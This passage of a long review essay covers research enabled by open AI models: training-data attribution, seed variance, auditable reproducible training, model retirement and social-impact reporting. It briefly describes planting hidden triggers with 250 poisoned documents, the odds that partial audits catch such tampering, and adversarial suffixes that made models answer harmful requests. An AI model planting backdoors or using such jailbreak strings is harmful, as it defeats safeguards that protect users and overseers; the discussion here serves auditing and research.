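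For each question, the researchers calculated a *gradient*, the direction in which the weights would have to change to improve the answer. They did the same for each document. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document should help with the question, and if they point in opposite directions, it should hurt. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the researchers averaged the scores within each category.

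The categories that helped with social reasoning were unlike those that helped with the other three benchmarks. The social reasoning profile correlated with the others at only 0.06 to 0.22, while those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains that answers to the social questions drew heavily on stories, customer-support exchanges and question-and-answer threads. The other benchmarks drew more on technical documents and science writing.

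Matlin and colleagues then trained the model further to unlearn the most influential documents. For comparison, they had it unlearn random documents on the same topics. They did this for all 24 topics with three random seeds each, making 72 pairs.

| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy from unlearning influential documents (median, percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning (SocialIQA) | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
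| Scientific knowledge (MMLU) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science knowledge (MMLU) | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Scientific reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

This is good evidence that the method found text that matters for social reasoning, but poor evidence for the other three abilities. For scientific reasoning, the random documents mattered more. The scores also depend on how they are calculated. The category that helped most with social reasoning, a mixture of literature and customer support, seemed to hurt scientific reasoning in the main analysis but to help it when the researchers gave weight to whether the model had answered correctly. Unlearning is only a substitute for the most direct test, retraining the model without those documents.

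*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a version of that direct test. The researchers looked for the tuning examples behind various Olmo behaviours, such as using bold type or telling people that their feelings are valid. They removed those examples and repeated a low-compute version of the tuning. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random, whichever selection method they used.

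Refusing harmful requests was an exception, which fits with what Goodfire found. Ai2 (2026) reports that one stage of Olmo's tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, improved its general abilities but made it more willing to help with dangerous requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which an answer that complied was marked as better than one that refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the method as a way to predict such effects before training. The method also revealed an effect that nobody had thought to test for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond.

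Computing power is a barrier to this kind of work, as is access to the data. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics chips, more than some groups need to train a small model.

### Training the same model ten times

A model's starting weights and the order of its training data both depend on a random seed, so a finding from one training run may be partly luck. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained each of the five smallest Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters) nine more times with new seeds, keeping the code, data and other settings the same.

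Overall accuracy was very similar across seeds, but the individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On a test with four options, chance agreement is about 25 per cent, so two models that differed only in their seed gave the same answer to roughly 62 per cent of the questions. A rebuild can therefore match the original model's score but differ from it on many of the questions it gets right.

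Two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy and sudden jumps in their training error. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model. Someone who had trained that model only once might have got one of these runs and drawn the wrong conclusion about its size or data.

### Why the same recipe gives a different model

Even with the same random seed, two training runs seldom end with identical weights. Computers round numbers after almost every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips split it differently. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow.

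*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. When multiplying two numbers and adding a third, some software rounds once and some rounds twice. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, but Nvidia's do not by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on different makes of chip, and changing the number of chips usually changes the order in which the model reads its data. Most training software has a "deterministic mode", but this makes a run repeatable only on the same machine.

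These effects make it hard to catch a dishonest developer. If a retrained model differs slightly from the published one, outsiders can't tell whether rounding caused the difference or the developer added undisclosed data.

### An auditable training run

Gensyn, a company that builds systems for training models on many people's computers, released OPEN-1B in September 2026 to make exact checks possible. On every type of chip, its software, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order, rounds after multiplying and again after adding, and treats the tiniest numbers as zero. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The training data also stays in the same order however many chips share the work.

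Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, which took 48 Nvidia H100 chips about four weeks. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash of the model's state after each step. To check a step, an auditor replays the work of all 48 chips one after another on a single machine, which can be an ordinary computer, and compares the resulting hash with the published one. If the hashes match, the declared data and code produced that step.

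At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, or about a day for the 100 steps between two checkpoints. Replaying the whole run would take that GPU more than two years, so they want many volunteers to check different parts.

A partial audit is more likely to catch tampering spread throughout training than tampering confined to a single step. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute gave models a hidden trigger by adding only 250 documents to their training data. If somebody had scattered 250 undisclosed documents at random through OPEN-1B's training, the documents would have affected about 215 of its 810 blocks of 100 steps. Auditors who replayed ten random blocks would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one affected block. If all the documents had gone into a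 single step, the chance would be about 1 per cent. Only a complete audit could rule out such tampering, and Donaghy and colleagues do not report one by outsiders.

Even a complete audit would prove only that Gensyn used the data it published. A harmful document in the public dataset would pass the audit. Donaghy and colleagues also describe RepOps as "proprietary", so auditors may have to trust Gensyn's software.

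The exact arithmetic made training much slower. Donaghy and colleagues measured the speed of several set-ups on the same 48 chips.

| Set-up | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software (PyTorch), 16-bit numbers | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit numbers | 129,100 |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit numbers | 217,500 |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit numbers, with a hash at every step | 169,400 |

Donaghy and colleagues summarise the slowdown as about fivefold compared with ordinary software. But for the released model, Gensyn used the set-up in the last row of the table, which is nearly seven times slower than ordinary software. Ordinary software could have processed the same data in about four days. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the time added by hashing by doing it on the graphics chips.

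Because of the slowdown and its limited resources, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B's average benchmark score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. The comparison can't separate the effect of the 8-bit numbers from that of the smaller amount of text. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to accept even a fivefold slowdown.

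### Does anyone retrain a model to check it?

In the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one participant argued that people retrain models to improve them, and that nobody will rebuild OLMo or Pythia just to check the result. Volunteers at Debian, a free operating system, rebuild software packages before distributing them, but retraining a model costs far more, earns no academic credit and doesn't produce an identical copy.

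Past rebuilds mostly support this. EleutherAI and Hugging Face wanted models and methods that people could use, and van der Wal and colleagues wanted to study the effects of random seeds. The 45 training runs by van der Wal's team confirmed in passing that Pythia's published code and data give consistent results, but only for small models. Some of the team had also worked on the original Pythia.

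Retraining a model becomes cheaper with time, but by the time it is cheap, few people still depend on the model. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced the largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in 24 hours for $672. He had to use other text because OpenAI had never released GPT-2's training data.

Outsiders can check a model without retraining all of it, by resuming from a late checkpoint or replaying a few steps. Goodfire's researchers changed one part of Olmo's tuning at a time and compared the results with Ai2's official checkpoints. OPEN-1B also shows that retraining can produce an identical model, at least for developers willing to pay for it. The forum participant is probably right that full retraining will remain rare, but most of what researchers have learned from open data and checkpoints didn't require it.

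### How far open models trail closed ones

Research on open models is more useful if those models are not too far behind the ones most people use. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Newer estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with what they measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on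 the length of the tasks that models can complete. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag in hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a furniture assembly test.

*How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged behind closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) suspects that the leading Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, though he considers their models strong. He expects open models to struggle more in fields such as law and accounting, where less training data is public. All these figures exclude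 models that companies have not released.

Fully open models are further behind. Feuer estimates that Snowball, which Marin released in October 2026, is 9 to 15 months behind open-weight models of similar size. Snowball has 67 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion for each token, while Ergo has about 1.1 trillion and uses 55 billion. Snowball is therefore probably well over a year behind the best closed models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), however, reports that a fully open model using only 2.8 billion parameters per token matched or beat open-weight models with a similar number. This doesn't show that fully open models can compete at larger sizes.

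### Whether findings carry over to frontier models

Small models are clearly no use for some questions. OPEN-1B scores 25.9 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would give 25 per cent, so nobody can use it to study how a model learns law or medicine. The small Pythia models did no better than chance on four of the eight tests that van der Wal and colleagues used. Researchers also can't learn how a stronger model would behave during a week-long project by studying a model that can't carry one out.

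Other patterns seem to continue as models grow. In the Pythia runs, internal representations of grammar and meaning developed along similar paths at all five sizes. In the hidden-trigger experiment, which covered a wider range of sizes, 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, though, and both unusual Pythia runs were at the largest size, so some problems may appear only in larger models.

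Models of the same size can also differ because of their training, as the experiment with random rewards showed. A finding about Olmo might therefore fail to apply to Claude for reasons unrelated to size. Matlin and colleagues are repeating their analysis on two other fully open models, Comma 7B and DCLM 7B, but have not yet reported the results.

Experiments on open models are most convincing when they show that something can happen. Goodfire showed that one round of tuning can both improve a model's general abilities and weaken its refusals. The developer of a closed model can look for the same problem in its own data, and outsiders, who can't search that data, can test whether a new version refuses less often than the last.

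Outsiders can test a finding on closed models through an API if it predicts something visible in the models' output. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, an open model, to find strings of apparent nonsense that made it answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5, but only about 2 per cent of the time on Claude 2. Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why the attack worked so much better on OpenAI's model.

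## Records of model behaviour and social impact over time

Researchers studying a fully open model can go back to any published checkpoint and test it. With a closed model, they can measure change only if somebody tested the old version and saved its answers while it was still available. Measuring a model's effects on people over months or years also requires records of who uses it and what they do with its answers.

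### What a long-run study needs

Suppose a group wants to know whether a chatbot's medical advice is improving. Every month it sends the same 500 questions, with the same wording and settings, to a version of the model identified by its date. It also runs the test twice on the same day, because models often answer a repeated question differently. If 3 per cent of answers differ between the two same-day runs, a 4 per cent difference between March and June is poor evidence that the model has changed.

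The group should save every answer in full and record how it accessed the model. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that a model's developer, a cloud company and a reseller may all offer it under the same name but with different versions or default settings. The group also needs some data on what patients actually ask, or it may spend years tracking questions that hardly anyone sends.

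### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Its most widely reported result came from the prime-number test mentioned earlier. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 primes in March but only 2.4 per cent in June.

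In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100 per cent and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would score 0. If half the numbers were composite, both would score 50. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They judged all four versions equally bad at the task.

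Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, adding 500 composite numbers.

| Version | Primes recognised | Composites recognised | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

On the balanced test GPT-4 still did worse in June, but the March version had evidently not been calling everything prime. The two teams probably disagreed because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in 5 or an even digit. Calling those numbers composite and all the others prime would give a score of about 84 per cent, the same as GPT-4's in March. GPT-4 may not have used that rule, but its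 score doesn't show that it could do better.

### A change in behaviour or a loss of ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's abilities from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt. They argue that a model gets its abilities from its long and expensive initial training, which companies don't repeat for an update. The cheaper tuning that follows can bring out an ability or suppress it. The roles of the two stages are less distinct now that companies also use large amounts of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, but the difference between ability and behaviour still matters when interpreting a lower score.

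In the prime-number test, the prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version did so, writing 638 characters on average, while the June version mostly just answered yes or no, averaging 4 characters. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to reason, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent. Most of the drop in accuracy is therefore about what one would expect if the model had stopped writing out its reasoning. To show that it had lost an ability, testers would have to try other prompts, such as asking for the remainder after each division, and even if those failed, a better prompt might still exist.

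The other tests had mixed results. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except that the survey and sensitive-question rows give the share of questions the model answered at all, and the code row gives the share of programs that ran exactly as written.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | 97.6 | 23.4 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
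| Sensitive questions | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Factual questions needing several steps | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
| Writing code | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| US medical exam | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |

A model that declines to give an opinion hasn't necessarily become worse, and some people would call the change an improvement. The code result is also doubtful evidence of decline, because the June GPT-4 tended to add text around its code, and the original test counted this as a failure whether or not the code was correct. GPT-4's fall on the medical exam, which had 340 questions, is small enough to be due to chance.

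Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become less willing to follow instructions, which would explain several of the changes. But they compared only two dates, which is too few to establish a trend, and they cite ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers continuously and found mostly small shifts of under 5 per cent. OpenAI denied having made GPT-4 worse to save money, and Zaharia confirmed that the paper did not allege this. AI as Normal Technology notes that this does little to help people whose software depended on the old behaviour.

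Chen and colleagues published their prompts and all the models' answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor thanked them for making the work easy to check. Anyone can still read the 2023 outputs of GPT-3.5 versions that have since been withdrawn.

### What disappears with a retired model

Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI released in 2021, was one of the first big losses for researchers. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw the model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement, but researchers who got a different result with it would not know whether the original paper was wrong or the models differed.

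Small studies can quickly lose access to the models they test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) finished testing fifteen models in June 2026, and by 17 August ten of them were no longer available. The study saved its raw outputs, so others can still check the analysis. It also mentions Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer submit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003.

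Dong and colleagues used a language model to find every model mentioned in 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. They checked 100 papers by hand and found the extraction about 95 per cent accurate. They found that 20,575 papers used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, the companies had deprecated at least one version used in 71.6 per cent of these papers and shut down at least one used in 34.3 per cent. In 1,348 papers, every closed model from these companies had been shut down.

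The 34.3 per cent figure is better evidence of lost results than the 71.6 per cent figure, because companies often keep a deprecated model running for months. Even a paper that used a shut-down model may have used it only for a minor comparison. Dong and colleagues also had to guess many model versions, since only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. When a paper listed only "GPT-4", they applied the retirement date of the whole GPT-4 line.

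Medical research has the same problem. Academic publishing takes up much of the time a model is available. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 5,242 papers whose abstracts named a specific model. In 42 per cent of the mentions, the model had been retired by the time the paper came out or would be within two years. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 months after its release, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after that.

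The losses have probably grown since these counts. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo accounted for 42 per cent of the mentions in the medical study, and OpenAI had scheduled both for retirement on 23 October 2026 and the original GPT-5 for 11 December.

Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can test whether a surprising result depended on the exact wording of a prompt, though the finding may still be true. Dong and colleagues cite a review in which none of 85 studies that used OpenAI's models could be fully reproduced, and withdrawn models were one of several causes. Blankvoort (2026) adds in *The benefits of open-source AI* that many researchers now use closed models to judge other models' answers. Withdrawing one of these judges can prevent an exact rerun even when the model under test is open.

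### Promises to keep old models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, promises to store the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but not to keep the models available. From that date, the promise also covers models with significant internal use. Anthropic accepts that retiring models restricts research, but says that the cost of offering models to the public grows roughly in line with their number. Anthropic could bring back an old model one day, but until then the promise doesn't help anyone who wants to repeat an experiment on it.

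Claude 3 Opus is a partial exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant requests liberally, but it does not commit to doing the same for other models. It chose Opus 3 partly because users were fond of it, though a researcher might have more use for a less popular model that appeared in hundreds of papers.

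OpenAI also made an exception for Codex after researchers complained. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes Sam Altman's promise to "continue to support it for researchers!" But OpenAI decided who qualified, and offered access only for a limited, unspecified time. It then kept dated versions of its newer models for only three months. It has since kept some models much longer, and GPT-4 was still available in July 2026, more than three years after its release.

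Even willing companies can't always guarantee the lasting access that Michaelov and colleagues want. In 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Researchers can prepare for a model's retirement. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist on which authors would record the exact version, how they accessed it, any announced retirement date and the cost of the work. Authors would also release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state plainly that nobody will be able to repeat the study exactly. Others could rescore the saved outputs, but they could put new questions only to the substitute, which is a different model.

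### Who reports on social impact

Developers seldom publish much about their models' effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML in 2026, compared 186 reports that developers issued alongside new models with 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 contained evaluations by both. Like the audit of test reporting described earlier, the study was a project of the EvalEval Coalition, and some contributors had worked on models it covered.

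The researchers looked for seven kinds of impact and scored how much detail each report gave on each kind, from 0 to 3. A report got 0 if it gave nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 if readers could properly understand how the evaluation worked. For energy use and financial cost, a report could also get 1 for technical details that would let someone estimate them. Two people made 390 judgements independently and agreed exactly on 85 per cent of them.

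| Kind of impact | Developers' release reports with nothing on it | Average score of release reports | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.91 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.72 | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 59% | 0.66 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.54 | 164 |
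| Labour of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0.12 | 0 |

The average scores combine the paper's quarterly figures, weighted by number of models. The last column counts results for individual models, so a study of ten models can add ten to it.

Reuel and colleagues report an average score of 0.77 for everything developers published and 2.64 for outsiders. This comparison overstates the outsiders' lead, because a release report scored zero on each subject it left out, while an outside study of bias was scored only on bias, with no penalty for omitting energy. When only the subjects that release reports mentioned are counted, their average rises to about 1.7. Outsiders still gave more detail, but much of the original gap comes from subjects that developers left out. Reuel and colleagues also say that the gap holds for all seven kinds of impact, but their statistical model clearly supports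 this for only six, and the seventh, labour, had no outside results to compare.

The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a detailed account of a poor test can score 3. They show that releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee much reporting on social impact. Google's release reports averaged 1.30 and Meta's 1.18, compared with 0.61 for EleutherAI, 0.60 for Ai2, 0.51 for Anthropic and 0 for xAI. However, makers of open models tended to disclose more about financial cost, and probably about energy.

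### Less reporting over time

Across all seven subjects, release reports averaged about 0.84 in 2022, 0.58 in 2023, 0.55 in 2024 and 0.42 in the first nine months of 2025. The fall was steepest for energy and emissions, from 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in 2025.

Part of this decline could come from new companies entering the market and reporting little, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta described its tests for bias in detail for its early models, OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely in its latest release. The average rose from 0.28 to 0.66 between the second and third quarters of 2025, but only 11 models came out in the third quarter, so this may not have been a lasting recovery.

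OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it. Late results can still help researchers, but by then customers have chosen the model and built products on it.

The researchers interviewed ten people, mostly in the United States, to find out why reporting is so thin. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil-society group. One company employee said evaluations get done if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad. Others blamed a lack of staff and of good methods, particularly for labour and privacy.

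These explanations are plausible, especially for energy, which many developers had reported a few years earlier. But ten people recruited through the researchers' own contacts can't represent the industry. The interviewers also showed them charts of the trends before asking for an explanation, so they may have been explaining a decline they hadn't noticed themselves.

### What outsiders can and cannot measure

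Outsiders are often better placed than companies to measure biased answers, offensive content and differences between languages. They need only the model's output, can compare several companies' models in the same way, and have no product to protect. People who speak a language or belong to a community may also notice problems that a company's own tests miss. However, Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders mostly tested American models, followed by Chinese ones, and largely neglected models with few users.

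On other subjects, outsiders depend on developers, who alone have complete records of where their training data came from, how much computing they used and what they paid. Anyone can run an open-weight model and measure the electricity it uses, but this doesn't show how much electricity its training took or how efficiently a company's own data centres run it. The study found 18 outside results on the environmental impact of Google's models, some of which have open weights, and none for Anthropic's. Outside results on financial cost scored only about 1 for detail.

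Even a cooperative developer has to decide which emissions to count. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues estimated that training BLOOM emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, counting only the electricity used for computing. The estimate rose to about 50 tonnes when they included the manufacture of the equipment and the power it drew while idle. A single figure is therefore of little use to readers unless the company also states what it covers.

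Usually only developers know how their models are made, but journalists have uncovered some of the labour conditions involved. In January 2023 the magazine Time reported, based on interviews with workers and internal documents, that workers in Kenya employed by a contractor of OpenAI had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse. Investigations like this can expose bad conditions, but they can't show how common such conditions are unless companies disclose how many people they employ, where and on what terms.

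### Public collections of conversations

Companies also hold most of the evidence about how people use chatbots. Researchers have collected some themselves by offering free access in return for the conversations. For WildChat, Wenting Zhao and colleagues at Cornell, Ai2 and elsewhere put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public web page in April 2023 and asked visitors to let them publish their chats. A year later they had a million conversations from more than 200,000 IP addresses. The operators of Chatbot Arena published a similar dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, with conversations involving 25 models.

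WildChat contains the full text of conversations, so researchers can study questions its creators didn't anticipate. Publishing the full text also puts users' privacy at risk. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found that people revealed personal details in unexpected places, such as documents they wanted translated, and that software for removing names and addresses missed sensitive subjects like drug use.

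Company reports cover far more people but show outsiders only totals. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Harvard described about 1.1 million sampled ChatGPT conversations. Software classified the conversations so that nobody on the team needed to read them. The researchers checked the software by comparing its labels with human labels on WildChat conversations. Anthropic publishes similar figures for Claude in its Economic Index.

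The three sources differ on what people use chatbots for. In WildChat, about 62 per cent of a sample of English conversations involved creative writing or help with writing, and 7 per cent involved coding. OpenAI classed about a quarter of ChatGPT messages as writing and 4 per cent as programming. Most of the rest were practical advice and requests for information. In Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, computing and mathematical work accounted for 37 per cent of Claude's use.

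These figures differ because the products attract different people and the researchers defined their categories differently. WildChat also contains many copies of one long template for writing image prompts, which raises the share for writing. No single source can therefore accurately describe how people use AI in general. WildChat is more useful for finding uses that are not visible in a company's categories, while the company reports are better for estimating how common a use is on that company's product.

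### Who is missing

WildChat's visitors had to find a page on Hugging Face, a site that mostly attracts people who work with AI, and accept that strangers might read their chats. They didn't need an account, which probably appealed to people in countries where OpenAI offers no service and to people seeking material they would not request under their own names. At least one of two automatic filters flagged more than 10 per cent of users' messages as toxic, but that proportion is weak evidence of how ordinary ChatGPT users behave.

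OpenAI's study has different gaps. It covered consumer accounts and left out business customers, software that uses the API, people who said they were under 18 and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats. It therefore can't show how teenagers, hospitals or employers use ChatGPT.

None of these collections includes people who are affected by a model without using it. If an employer asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, the log contains the employer's request and perhaps the applicants' names, but not what happened to the rejected applicants.

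### From a model's answers to effects on people

Reuel and colleagues restricted their study to impacts that can be evaluated before anyone builds a model into a product. They left out effects such as lost trust or greater inequality, which depend on how people use the model. A test for biased answers may indicate a risk of discrimination, but measuring discrimination requires tracking decisions made about real people.

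A simple calculation shows how much lies between the two. The number of people harmed by wrong advice about medicine doses is roughly:

conversations × share about doses × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers that cause harm

Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a week, one in 1,000 is about a medicine dose, 2 per cent of those get a wrong answer, and one wrong answer in 20 leads to harm. The chatbot would then harm 1,000 people a week. A benchmark estimates only the share of answers that are wrong. Estimating the share of conversations about doses requires data on use, and estimating the share of wrong answers that lead to harm requires finding out what people did next, since many would check the packet or ask a pharmacist. If each of the three shares could be twice or half as large, the number of people harmed could be anywhere from 125 to 8,000 a week.

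Records of a chatbot's behaviour don't show what would have happened without it. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June 2023 than in March, but this doesn't mean fewer people broke the law, because they could have found the same information elsewhere. The usual solution is to run an experiment that randomly assigns people to different conditions.

In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI reported an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier at the end and to socialise less. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of the other way round. To find out which caused the other, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random. In a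 longer study, they would also need the company to leave the model unchanged.

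## Surveys, interviews and forum studies of the people who do the work

In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond summed up a common argument for open-source software as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read a program, one of them will notice its faults. LAION makes a similar argument for open datasets. Whether it holds for AI models depends on how many people look, how long they keep looking and what they look for. Researchers have studied this by reading forums, counting comments and surveying the people who do the work.

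### What members of r/LocalLLaMA want

Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments that members of the r/LocalLLaMA forum wrote between March 2023 and January 2025. Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2023 that Chatbot Arena and the forum's comments were pretty much the only two evaluations of language models he trusted.

The researchers used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, chose 23 relevant to their questions, and focused on the posts with the most comments. They left out threads solely about closed models, and those about operating systems or particular home hardware. One researcher labelled the comments by theme and discussed the labels with the rest of the team. The paper gives two sizes for this sample, 134 and 124 posts, and two comment counts, 2,270 and 14,813. The smaller count may be the comments that the researcher labelled. Even the larger count is only 2 per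 cent of all the comments.

Members disagreed about what "open" means. Some wanted everything needed to rebuild a model. Others compared the weights to a program's icons, which they said open-source licences had never required anyone to release. A third group, whom Lee and colleagues call pragmatists, cared mainly about what they could do with a release. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless" because few people can afford to retrain the model, and considered the weights far more valuable.

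Lee and colleagues conclude that members judge openness mostly by its usefulness. Members ran models at home to keep control of them, protect private data, experiment and avoid refusals. One had seen a company's unannounced updates break their work, and another used a model in therapy and could not send patients' words to an outside server. Members reached different conclusions about cost. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API, but left out the cost of the hardware. Another estimated that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model non-stop for six years to earn back its price.

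The published list of labels mostly supports the conclusion. It records 284 comments about tinkering, 144 about cost and 129 about privacy. On the definition of openness, however, 58 comments concerned the strict use of terms and only 32 took the pragmatic view. These counts come from popular threads that the researchers selected, so they are good evidence that members hold these views but not a reliable measure of how many do.

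The study left out threads about closed models because its subject was open ones, but those threads were the most relevant to outside testing of ChatGPT or Claude. It therefore can't show how often members test closed models or how well they do it. Some members are able to, as they showed when they found signs of Claude behind Reflection 70B's API. Reddit's users also tend to be young and male, and the researchers had almost no information about this forum's members.

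### How an unfinished project attracts help

Lee and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a forum member posts something useful but incomplete, other members point out what is missing, and some of them then supply it. For example, one member tuned a model called WizardVicunaLM with a new training method but lacked the computing power for larger versions. After commenters asked for other sizes, several members lent their machines to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared compressed copies that others could run at home.

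In that case the community mostly helped to build something, but the same sequence can produce tests. When one member measured how much compression harmed a model's answers, others added their own measurements. When members showed off programs that look up documents before answering, commenters complained that nobody had measured the programs' accuracy, and discussed how to do so. One contributor then built AutoRAG, a toolkit that helps standardise such tests. Commenters also accused people of choosing favourable benchmarks, and those people usually responded with new tests or improved models.

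Measurements like these seem to be a small part of the conversation. The researcher labelled 101 comments as sharing personal experience, 100 as asking the author for more details, 24 as reporting bugs, and 4 as adding new data to the author's results. Some of the personal experience came from informal testing, and the researchers did not choose the threads to estimate such proportions. But most people in these discussions were asking questions or giving advice.

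### Brief attention on Hugging Face

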